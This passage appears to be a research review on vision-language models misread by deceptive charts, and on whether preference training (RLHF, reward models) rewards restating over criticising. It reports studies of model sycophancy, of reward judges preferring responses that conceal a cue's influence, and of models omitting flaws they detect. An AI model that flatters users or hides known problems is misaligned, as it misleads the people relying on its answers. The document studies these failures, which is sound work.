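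The researchers suggest using a detector to decide which charts need correcting. This helps only if the detector raises few false alarms. On Misviz, GPT-4.1 caught 94% of misleading charts but also flagged 39% of sound ones. If a detector performed the same way, 12% of charts were misleading, and correcting the flagged charts produced the same average gains and losses as it did for Qwen2-VL-7B, correction would gain about 2.2 right answers per hundred charts and lose about 2.5.

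When Tonglet and colleagues asked the text model to reason step by step from the table, the loss on sound charts almost disappeared for Qwen2-VL-7B and became a small gain for InternVL2.5-8B. But the effect varied across models and methods, so step-by-step reasoning is not a dependable remedy.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ChartCynics avoids excessive suspicion of sound charts. Its untrained version answered 94.3% of questions about 122 standard charts correctly, compared with 88.5% for ChartMoE, a model specialised in charts. This shows that the system can read sound charts well, but not whether ChartCynics makes the underlying model less accurate on them. Testing that would require running the same model on those charts with and without ChartCynics. Chen and colleagues tested their method only on misleading charts, so its effect on sound ones is unknown.

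### Repairing charts for human readers

The methods above aim to improve a model's answer, while *MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2025) also shows the user what is wrong with the chart. The user uploads a chart, and Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 check it against the 74 faults in the taxonomy by Lo and colleagues. The tool sorts the faults it finds by severity, highlights where they are and explains each one. Both models then write code for a corrected chart, and the user can ask for changes in a chat window. For the sales chart, the user should see a note about the axis next to a new version whose axis starts at zero.

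Das and Mueller tested the tool on 360 misleading and 90 sound charts. It identified faults with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.98, for an F1 score of 0.96. The same models scored 0.69 without the tool's structured prompts. The corrected charts addressed 82.5% of the faults the tool identified. Fixing a fault doesn't guarantee the new chart has the right values. Users can upload the original data in case extraction fails. An analysis takes two to three minutes.

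Five visualisation experts rated the tool's accuracy at 8.5 out of 10 and its suggestions at 8. One pointed out that the tool flagged financial charts whose axes don't start at zero, which can be a deliberate choice. The precision figure doesn't show how often this happens, because it covers faults across the whole collection and doesn't give the share of the 90 sound charts that the tool flagged.

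*VisAudit* (2026), a newer benchmark, is less encouraging about automatic repair. It tested whether agents could fix a fault when given a diagnosis, find and fix faults on their own, and check whether a repair had worked. It concludes that current agents are far from reliable and that their performance varies greatly with the type and number of faults.

Das and Mueller did not test the tool on ordinary readers, and there appears to be no published experiment on whether a model's correction improves people's judgement of a misleading chart. Evidence on other kinds of correction is mixed. Tonglet and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues (2022) in which automatic annotations on line charts helped readers resist misleaders. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026), however, describes correction as difficult once a misleading chart has spread,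 because readers' first impressions mostly persist.

Experiments by Correll and colleagues suggest that the form of the correction could matter. Their readers typed the correct values and still rated the change as more severe when the axis was truncated, so a model's answer that "sales rose by 10%" may not be enough to correct a reader's impression. A redrawn chart gives readers a different visual impression, but they may remember the first one. Researchers could show people the truncated sales chart followed by the percentage alone, a written explanation or a redrawn chart, and then ask how large the rise seems. They could also add mistaken warnings to sound charts to measure how much harm a false correction does.

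## Why a model that reads charts well can still be misled

In the test by Tonglet and colleagues, even GPT-5 did much worse on misleading charts than on sound ones. There are four plausible explanations for such a gap. On the sales chart with bars at 50 and 55 and an axis that starts at 45, they would look like this:

| Explanation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Perception | The model misreads the second bar as 60 |
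| Learned associations | The model treats a bar twice as tall as twice the sales, because that is true of most bar charts |
| Prior knowledge | The model associates the company with fast growth and describes the rise as a surge |
| Use | The model records that the axis starts at 45 but still answers that sales doubled |

More than one can apply to the same answer, but they predict different patterns of error.

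### Misjudged sizes and scales

Mukherjee and Ren (2025), in *EncQA*, tested nine models on 2,250 questions about 2,076 synthetic charts. The charts showed data through six visual channels: position, length, area, lightness, hue and shape. The questions covered eight tasks, and a model could not answer them from printed values or general knowledge. OpenAI's o1 had the best overall score, 73%, followed by GPT-4o with 67%. The results for two of the tasks differ sharply:

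| Task | Model | Position | Length | Area | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest | GPT-4o | 93% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| | o1 | 97% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| | InternVL2-26B | 83% | 100% | 85% | 72% |
| Read one value | GPT-4o | 54% | 38% | 20% | 16% |
| | o1 | 48% | 34% | 14% | 16% |
| | InternVL2-26B | 48% | 72% | 10% | 0% |

The two proprietary models almost always found the longest bar or the darkest circle, but they were poor at turning a length or a shade into a number. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value. The values came from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so a program that always answered "50" would have been right about 38% of the time. GPT-4o did no better than that on bars and much worse on areas and shades. Step-by-step reasoning helped with counting and averaging but not with reading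 single values, and larger models were not reliably better.

This combination of skills does little to protect a model from a truncated axis. Even a model that measured bar heights perfectly would be misled unless it also read the scale.

In *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)*, Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues found a similar split when they tested ten OpenAI and Google configurations on scatterplots in July and August 2025. With a few worked examples in the prompt, several models counted the clusters correctly more than 90% of the time. But no model located more than a quarter of the clusters to within the required distance.

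Two groups have repeated Cleveland and McGill's experiments on VLMs. In *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs*, Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2 and concluded that they beat people at judging bars and pies. That conclusion is probably wrong, because the two sets of errors seem to be in different units. The human errors are in percentage points, while the models were prompted to answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' average errors on bar charts were 0.08 to 0.28. If those were percentage points, the models would have measured bars to within a third of a pixel, since the images were 100 pixels high. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same errors are 8 to 28 percentage points, compared with about 2 for people.

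*Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026) supports this reading. It tested vision transformers, which most VLMs use as image encoders, on the position and length tasks. For the easiest of these tasks, the log errors it reports correspond to typical errors of 26 to 28 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 for people.

Reading the scale is a separate source of error. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) tested whether two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, could read the exact values of bars in very plain charts. Both were right about 97% of the time. The researchers then made pairs of charts that differed only in the height of the bar or only in the scale of the axis. When the height changed, the models read both charts correctly in about 95% of pairs. When the scale changed, Qwen read both correctly in 72% and InternVL in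 85%. Given their accuracy on the original charts, Qwen must have misread roughly a quarter of the charts with a new scale, and InternVL roughly an eighth. So even a model that reads bars almost perfectly on familiar scales can fail when the scale changes, although none of these charts was misleading.

Imprecise reading explains some of the errors on truncated axes. In the test by Chen and colleagues, models gave unrelated wrong answers to these charts slightly more often than the wrong answer the distortion suggests. Imprecise reading is a weak explanation for the errors on inverted axes, because it should produce many kinds of error, and in the same test nearly all the errors on those charts came from reporting the trend backwards.

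### Habits learned from ordinary charts

On most charts, a higher position means a larger value. A model can learn from them that a line sloping down shows a decline, without learning to check the axis, and it will nearly always be right. Mahbub and colleagues (2026) infer from the large errors on inverted axes that models rely heavily on the visible direction of a trend. They similarly attribute errors on unsuitable chart types to learned associations between a type of chart and its meaning. For example, a line joining unrelated categories looks like a trend because lines usually show trends.

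Table extraction results fit this explanation. InternVL2.5-8B usually extracted the right values from charts with truncated axes but rarely did so from charts with inverted axes. An inverted axis has the same tick labels in the opposite order, so the labels should be no harder to see. The charts differed in other ways too, but a gap this large suggests that the model read inverted axes as if they ran in the usual direction.

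On unsuitable chart types, the Qwen3-VL models' Deception Scores rise with size, from −0.17 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.34, 1.58 and 1.80 for those with 4, 8 and 32 billion. If the errors came from misreading the charts, the larger models should have made fewer of them. The larger models may have learned more firmly what a line chart normally means. The smallest model may also have scored low only because it hardly responded to the charts, as its results on other misleaders suggest.

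More direct evidence comes from charts that are accurate but unusual. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, drew the same data in different ways and asked the same ten types of question about each version. These are GPT-4o's scores when different visual properties represented the values:

| Properties that show the value | GPT-4o, correct |
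|---|---|
| Length | 17.6% |
| Colour | 21.1% |
| Size | 22.6% |
| Position | 41.2% |
| Length and position | 22.9% |
| Length, size and position | 53.4% |
| Length, size, position and colour | 27.7% |

An extra visual property can make a chart harder for a model to read. Adding length to position cut accuracy from 41.2% to 22.9%, and adding colour to the best combination, the ordinary bar chart in which a taller bar is also longer and larger, cut it by almost half. If the model read each property separately and combined them, an extra property should have helped or at least done no harm. The researchers conclude that models learn common chart patterns rather than general skills they can apply to new combinations. The models had extra instructions for reading the unusual charts, so not knowing what the marks meant is unlikely to be the only cause of the drop.

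Niu and colleagues looked for the relevant information inside the models, using a method called activation patching. Suppose a bar stands at 20 in one chart and at 25 in an otherwise identical one. The researchers run the model on the changed chart but replace its internal numbers for one region of the image with those from the original. If the model then goes back to preferring 20, that region carried the information about height. They measure the effect as:

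restoration = (M_patched − M_changed) ÷ (M_original − M_changed)

M, the log-probability of the answer "20" minus that of "25", measures which answer the model prefers. A restoration of 1 means that the patch fully restores the original preference, and 0 means that it has no effect. Patching the area around the top of the bar gave a restoration of 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL, while patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 for Qwen and 0.49 for InternVL.

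The researchers then took the height of a bar from one chart and the scale from another, and inserted both into a third run. Both models' answers moved towards the value implied by this combination. The models can therefore combine height with scale internally, which is needed to read a truncated chart correctly.

The explanation by habit could still be right, because Niu and colleagues analysed only charts that both models read correctly, and all the charts in their main set had vertical axes starting at zero. The same method could test the explanation directly. Researchers could give a model two charts with the same line but tick labels in opposite orders, then swap the model's internal numbers for those labels between the charts. If its answer about the trend stayed the same, the model would not be using the axis.

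### What the model already knows

Facts remembered from training can protect a model from a misleading chart. This seems to have happened with the real charts in the test by Tonglet and colleagues. In an early version of the study, 18 models averaged 33.5% accuracy on these charts, compared with 24% on CALVI and 21% on CHARTOM, which both use invented data.

Question format may explain part of the difference. All the questions about real charts were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing would get 25% to 33% of them right. Half of the CHARTOM questions asked for a free answer or a ranking, where guessing rarely works. CALVI is entirely multiple choice, so this objection doesn't apply to it. GPT-4o's correct answers about real charts it had not been shown are stronger evidence than these averages.

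Prior knowledge can also change how a model describes a chart that is not misleading. In *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) removed the country names from 100 charts and asked six models to summarise each chart and give an opinion on it. The prompt attributed each chart to 60 countries in turn. Another model rated how positive each answer was from 1 to 10, and its ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 150.

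The 60 countries form 1,770 possible pairs. The ratings differed significantly in 14.6% of pairs for Qwen2-VL-7B, the least affected model, and in 44.5% for GPT-4o-mini, the most affected. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the threshold the researchers used. Four of the six models were significantly more positive about high-income countries than about low-income ones. The other two, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL-7B, showed no significant difference.

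In one example, a chart shows unemployment falling overall with small fluctuations. Gemini 1.5 Flash emphasised the fall and praised the government when the prompt attributed the chart to Australia, but emphasised the fluctuations and called them "alarming" when the prompt attributed the same chart to South Sudan. Both descriptions could be accurate about the values, but their emphasis comes from the country's name. Similarly, a company's reputation could affect whether a model writes that the company's sales "rose slightly" or "surged" from 50 to 55.

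Some of these differences may be reasonable. A falling birth rate can be good news in one country and bad news in another, and the prompt asked for an opinion as well as a summary. Many of the charts were also false because their data came from somewhere other than the countries they named. The study measured tone, so it doesn't show that prior knowledge makes models misread values. Researchers could test that by altering the figures in a chart about a well-known subject and counting how often models report the original figure instead of the plotted one.

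The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt saying that the country was working hard to improve. This reduced the share of significantly different pairs from 44.5% to 24.2% for GPT-4o-mini, but raised it from 28.5% to 37.2% for Claude 3 Haiku.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also have the right information and not use it, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded an inverted axis in its description of a chart and then ignored it. Research on the internal workings of VLMs has found a similar problem that occurs before the model writes anything.

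*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on 3,968 questions about simple scatterplots with up to 16 points. Overall accuracy was 55% to 69%. All three models always counted the points correctly when there was one and never did when there were 16. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a model's internal numbers. The probes could recover the correct coordinates of points from the image encoder even when the model's answer was wrong. The researchers therefore attribute the errors to how information passes from the encoder to the language model.

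When given the correct coordinates as text, the models did much better on questions about one or a few points, so the language model could do the arithmetic once it had the numbers. On questions about patterns across many points, such as correlations and clusters, the coordinates generally made performance worse. More training on the same tasks improved the models but did not make them fully accurate.

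A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that a probe may rely on features the model itself doesn't use. The information might also be in a form the language model was never trained to read. In that case, the problem is closer to poor perception than to a failure to act on something the model noticed.

*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues on what they call "seeing but not believing". They measured attention, which is how heavily a model weights each part of its input, and found that VLMs may internally register the relevant part of an image but not make full use of it when deciding on an answer. This finding is about VLMs in general, but Zhang and colleagues found something similar for charts, where models often located the right region but read only an approximate value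 from it.

These studies show that extracting information and using it are separate steps and that either can fail, but not how often each failure occurs on misleading charts. A probe trained to detect inverted axes on charts like those in VisDeception could distinguish the two failures. If the probe detected the inversion on charts where the model reversed the trend, the model would have extracted the information but failed to use it.

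### Where models and people go wrong

To some extent, models struggle with the same charts as people, as we would expect if both were misled for the same reasons. *Understanding Graphical Perception in Data Visualization through Zero-shot Prompting of Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o-mini on seven of the tasks that Heer and Bostock had given to people. The model had to identify the smaller of two marked shapes and estimate its size as a percentage of the larger. It picked the smaller shape correctly 81% to 87% of the time, and the tasks that were hard for people were mostly hard for the model too.

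People estimate percentages more accurately from positions than from lengths or areas, but GPT-4o-mini's errors did not differ significantly between tasks. The model also depended on colour to choose the smaller shape. When Guo and colleagues removed the fill colours and left only the labels A and B, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. People did Cleveland and McGill's original task with only dots to mark the bars. The model probably had trouble finding the right shapes, which is a different problem from misjudging their sizes.

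Among misleading charts, people found those that use area easy and those with dual axes very hard, while models did much better on dual axes than on area. The *EncQA* results suggest that area is hard for models because reading a value from an area usually means comparing the mark with a legend. Models did worse at this than at reading from an axis. GPT-4o read a value from an area correctly only 20% of the time, though it always identified which of two charts had larger areas on average.

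The models averaged 35.5% on dual-axis questions, higher than people did, but they may not understand dual axes better. A model that guessed without reading the chart would score 25% to 33% on questions with three or four options. People may score lower because they read the chart easily but use the wrong axis, which leads them to a definite wrong answer. With only eight dual-axis questions, it is hard to tell whether the models avoided that mistake or couldn't read the charts.

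Models do relatively well when they can rely on text. In the early version of the study by Tonglet and colleagues, models scored 43.7% on charts whose bars or slices did not match the printed labels, one of their better scores. A model that reads the labels and ignores the drawing will answer questions about these charts correctly. Models scored 23.5% on charts with truncated axes and 27.4% on charts with inverted ones.

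### What chart benchmarks reward

Palmeiro and colleagues note that developers often report scores on ChartQA, ChartQAPro, CharXiv and ChartMuseum when they release a model. ChartQA, the oldest of the four, tests reading values and doing simple calculations from real charts. ChartQAPro has more varied and difficult questions, including some that a reader cannot answer from the chart. CharXiv uses charts from scientific papers, with questions that a reader can answer from the chart alone. ChartMuseum focuses on questions that require visual comparison.

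A model can do well on ChartQA without judging lengths or positions accurately. Mukherjee and Ren examined all 1,250 human-written questions in its test set and found that a model could answer 81% of them from text in the image, such as the number printed on a bar. They also listed the published ChartQA scores of the models they tested, which date from 2024:

| Model | ChartQA | EncQA |
|---|---|---|
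| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 67% |
| InternVL2-26B | 84.9% | 54% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 84.1% | 51% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 81.8% | 55% |

The four models score within 4 points of each other on ChartQA but 16 points apart on *EncQA*, where the answers are not printed on the chart. Specialised training doesn't necessarily close this gap. Zhang and colleagues found that ChartAssistant, a model trained on a very large collection of charts, did worse overall than general-purpose models on simplified versions of charts from its own training data.

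Harder questions about ordinary charts would not test whether a model is sceptical. If every axis in a benchmark runs upwards, a model that assumes the direction will give the same answers about trends as one that checks. Assuming is also quicker and rarely wrong, so training and testing on such charts can reward it. ChartQAPro's unanswerable questions reward a model for declining to answer, but a truncated bar chart contains all the information needed to answer, so the model has to notice a misleading axis rather than missing information.

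Rankings confirm that skill at reading ordinary charts and resistance to misleading ones do not always go together. In the early results of Tonglet and colleagues, the two models with the highest accuracy on CALVI's misleading charts came second and third from the bottom on ChartQA. Chance may partly explain this, since CALVI has only 45 such charts and most models scored close to guessing. But Li and colleagues also found almost no correlation between accuracy on clean charts and resistance to misleading ones in their much newer test of web agents.

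Progress on ordinary charts still helps, because a model has to read a chart's values before it can correct a false impression. GPT-5 did better than older models on both misleading and sound charts. To find out how much of a high ChartQA score depends on the usual conventions, a developer could redraw the same charts without printed values, invert half of the axes, and ask the same questions.

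## Whether preference training rewards restatement over criticism

Benchmarks are not the only part of a developer's process that can reward an uncritical reading. Preference training may do so too, if raters or reward models prefer answers that repeat what a chart seems to show. Seto and colleagues suggest that agreeableness could make models fail at tasks where the truth matters more than a satisfying answer, such as judging charts. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, blame "alignment pressure" when a model notices a flaw in an image but leaves it out of its answer. Neither study tested that explanation. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

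1. Raters often miss the misleader in a chart.
2. Raters, and the reward models that imitate them, favour fluent, confident or agreeable answers.
3. An answer that criticises the chart therefore tends to lose to one that restates it.
4. Training carries this preference into the model.

For the sales chart, the restatement could be "Sales surged from 50 to 55", and the critical answer could be "Sales rose 10%, but the axis exaggerates the increase".

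### Raters who miss the misleader

In CALVI and CHARTOM, people answered fewer than half of the questions about misleading charts correctly. Raters may miss the same problems, and a rater who sees no problem has little reason to reward a model for raising one. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines an invisible failure as one that the user doesn't catch, so the user may thank the model for a wrong answer. Feedback from ordinary users is therefore also unreliable, since a user misled by a chart may click thumbs-up when the model repeats that "Sales surged."

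But comparing two answers is easier than reading a chart unaided, because the critical answer mentions the axis and the rater only has to check where it starts. Developers can also give raters the underlying data or hire people who know charts. Nobody seems to have measured how much these things help. They might not help enough, since readers in Correll and colleagues' study got an exaggerated impression even when they knew the values. A rater could likewise confirm that the axis starts at 45 and still feel that "surged" fits the chart better.

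### What raters and reward models favour

The main evidence for a bias towards agreeable answers comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. An influential study by Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined what makes an answer win a comparison. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, summarise the result: answers that fitted the user's beliefs were more likely to win, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference training.)

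OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). So rewarding users' approval apparently pushed the model towards agreement, but another reward in the same training process had been limiting this effect.

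Vision-language models are also sycophantic, often more so about images than about text. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) asked six models yes-or-no questions about images, then asked the same questions about written descriptions that contained the answer. When they added a user's opinion, GPT-4o changed 12.4% of its answers about images and 7.5% of those about text. For the largest InternVL2 model, the figures were 13.1% and 0.1%. Repeated pressure can have a much larger effect. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, the most affected model deferred to the user in its reasoning in 95.7% of cases on a set of medical images.

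Models do not always accept a mistaken question. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) includes two examples in which the question misidentifies something in the image. GPT-5.4 answers as if the question were right, while Qwen3.6-Plus corrects the mistake and still gives the user an answer.

A neutral question about a chart differs from all of these tests because the user hasn't stated a belief for the model to agree with, and the false impression comes from how the chart is drawn. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, a rater whom the truncated axis has convinced that sales soared would prefer the answer "surged", even if the user had expressed no opinion. The researchers expect this bias to be strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, but they present this as a conjecture.

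Developers also use reward models, or other VLMs acting as judges, to score far more answers than people could. Many of these judges barely use the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three sets of human or automated preferences about images. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on average. The reward models had learned shortcuts from the wording of the answers, and these transferred so poorly that accuracy fell from 91.4% on new examples from the set they were trained on to 68.1% on examples from the other sets.

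*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for general-purpose VLMs. When the image was removed, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell by 1.0 point on one benchmark and 3.2 points on another. A judge that ignores the chart cannot check whether an axis starts at 45.

Reading images more accurately would only partly solve this. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a correct answer and a version of it with a false claim about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of cases. That total includes 14.0% where it also misread the image when asked about it directly, and 16.4% where it read the image correctly.

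Reward models can also add biases that people don't have to the same degree. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models favour vague answers more than human annotators do, and that language models used as judges are particularly prone to favouring vague and sycophantic answers. "Sales surged" is vaguer than "Sales rose by 10%", so a reward model might score it higher even if most raters did not prefer it.

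Still, the bias is not universal. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states a false belief and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so they favoured the corrections on most prompts.

Judges are improving as well. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, collected 5,211 pairs of answers with expert labels. The best models of early 2025 agreed with the experts 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *BaseReward* (2025) beat the previous best result on another benchmark, VL-RewardBench, by 14.2%. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, gave a judge a checklist for each image and instruction, which brought a 30-billion-parameter model close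 to GPT-5.4. A checklist for a chart could include whether the answer mentions a misleading axis.

### Whether a caveat loses the comparison

A bias towards agreeable answers doesn't establish that preference training rewards restating a chart over criticizing it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) provides the closest evidence that it might. Models answered prompts that contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion. In some responses they said the cue had influenced them, and in others they gave the same answer without mentioning it. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, preferred the responses that didn't mention the cue's influence 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written them.

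Like a note about an axis, such an admission tells the user how far to trust the answer. But it exposes a fault in the model's own reasoning, which may look worse to a judge than a fault in someone else's chart. The researchers had also told GPT-4o to reward responses that followed the user's instructions, and some prompts asked the model to disregard the cue, so admitting to using it could count as disobedience. The preference for concealment persisted for prompts without that instruction. Length may also have contributed, because choosing the shorter response favoured concealment 69% to 82% of the time.

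Other evidence suggests that raters could prefer an answer with a caveat, since they may see the caveat as a sign of thoroughness. Zou and colleagues define an informative answer as one that adds explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one of their benchmarks, people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs. The model judges favoured informative answers too strongly. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when the less informative answer was the right choice, and still 45 points lower after the researchers made the answers equally long. A sentence explaining that the axis starts at 45 makes an answer more informative, so the same bias could favour answers that include it.

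The bias could work against a different kind of criticism, which is that an image doesn't support the answer the user wants. In one example, the question is about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer says that the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name and claims that it is written on a bench. The judge prefers the invented name, although the same model answers correctly that the name isn't visible when asked about this directly. A warning about a truncated axis adds information to an answer, whereas "the chart doesn't show whether the lighting caused the fall" denies the user a conclusion they may have wanted. Preference training might therefore encourage warnings about axes but discourage objections to cherry-picked data or unsupported causal claims.

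The judge's instructions probably matter too. Models asked to look for misleading charts flag many sound ones, so a judge with similar instructions might reward a warning whether or not it was correct. Judges with other instructions can be too lenient. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tested whether models could judge code that reproduces or edits charts. The models accepted too much of the code, and those trained with reinforcement learning were unexpectedly biased towards leniency.

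The idea that raters score criticism lower than restatement because they prefer agreeable answers is the least certain part of the argument. It may be true of only some kinds of caveat, and raters might score an untrue caveat as highly as a true one.

### How a 60% preference can become a 98% habit

Suppose that raters do prefer the restatement, but only slightly, choosing it in 60% of comparisons. Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

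P(restatement wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_R − r_C))

Here r_R is the reward for the restatement and r_C the reward for the critical answer. Solving for the difference gives:

r_R − r_C = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

The developer then trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. A standard objective is:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

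The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the penalty for moving. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this penalty.) At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That is true only if r(y) − β × ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer y, where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer and π(y) is the trained model's. Rearranging gives:

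π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β)

Training multiplies the odds of restating rather than criticising by e^(reward gap/β). With a reward gap of ln 1.5 and a β of 0.1, that factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that began evenly split between the two answers would end up restating 98% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the penalty and on how the raters lean. These are the shares of restatements after training from an even split:

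| Raters choose the restatement | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a β of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, and as the penalty weakens, it gives the majority's preferred answer more often. If raters instead chose the critical answer 60% of the time, the same training would nearly eliminate restatement. The result also depends on how often the model restated before training. With a 60% preference for restatement and a β of 0.1, a model that started at 10% would rise to 87%, and one that started at 1% would rise to 37%.

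This calculation assumes that the model has only two possible answers, that the reward model matches the raters' choices exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same optimum under similar assumptions.

Real training departs from all of these assumptions. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and apply a single scoring rule to many kinds of request, so a bias learned from other subjects could spread to charts or outweigh a bias specific to them. Training usually ends before reaching the optimum. Developers also combine several rewards and may rescale them, so a β of 0.1 can be a weak penalty in one system and a strong one in another.

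The result changes further when there are many possible answers. Shapira and colleagues show that a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a higher average reward for it. Suppose raters choose the restatement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings of answers to a chart, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the critical answer is especially convincing. The restatement still wins 54% of comparisons overall. But its average reward advantage is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so light training would slightly favour criticism. Under heavier training, a few answers with unusually high rewards can dominate and reverse the direction again.

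Shapira and colleagues also checked the mechanism on real models by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its instruction-tuned predecessor. The prompts were text questions that included a false belief, so the results support the mechanism but don't measure the size of its effect for charts.

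### How much preference training changes real models

If the 98% calculation were typical, sycophancy should jump at the preference stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for such a jump in three open language models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. On one of their three benchmarks, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. This table gives the share of answers that sided with the user, where 50% would be neutral:

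| Model | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Most of the sycophancy was already there after instruction tuning. Across all three benchmarks, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase in the table after instruction tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which followed preference training.

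The preference data leaned towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal representations associated with sycophantic answers, and the chosen answers scored higher along it than the rejected ones in all three model families. But instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and these were about as sycophantic on average.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming preference training, but all three models are small. Much of their instruction data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, so raters' preferences may have entered the data indirectly.

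The answer may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every pretrained model deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Pretrained models largely did not drop a correct answer when the user objected, but every version from later in training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up answers they held firmly about as often as answers they held loosely.

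If charts work the same way, a model may defer to a misleading caption because of pretraining, and give in to a user who insists on a false reading because of later training. However, neither study used images or tested whether a model gives an unprompted warning when nobody has made a false claim.

### Other causes of the same behaviour

Poor perception can also produce restatement, because a model that misreads the axis has nothing to flag. It may also cause some of the sycophancy. Pi and colleagues suspect that VLMs give in to users more readily on images than on text because they receive far less training on images and so are less confident about them. When the researchers lowered the image resolution, the models changed their answers more often. Training a model to stick to the truth made it resist users' corrections as well as their mistakes. Similarly, training a model only on misleading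 charts might make it flag charts that are not misleading.

Models sometimes fail to mention problems they can detect. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tested models on requests that conflicted with an image, for example by referring to an object that wasn't there. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the problem in 31% of cases when given only the request, but identified it in 83% when asked about it directly. GPT-4o mentioned the problem in its written reasoning in 41% of cases, but in its final answer in only 18%. When the researchers required both models to ask a clarifying question, more than 94% of their questions addressed the problem.

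These results show that models often leave out flaws they can identify. They are weaker evidence of how well models identify flaws, because every request contained one, so a model that started reporting flaws in everything would also have scored higher. The results also don't show which stage of training caused the omissions.

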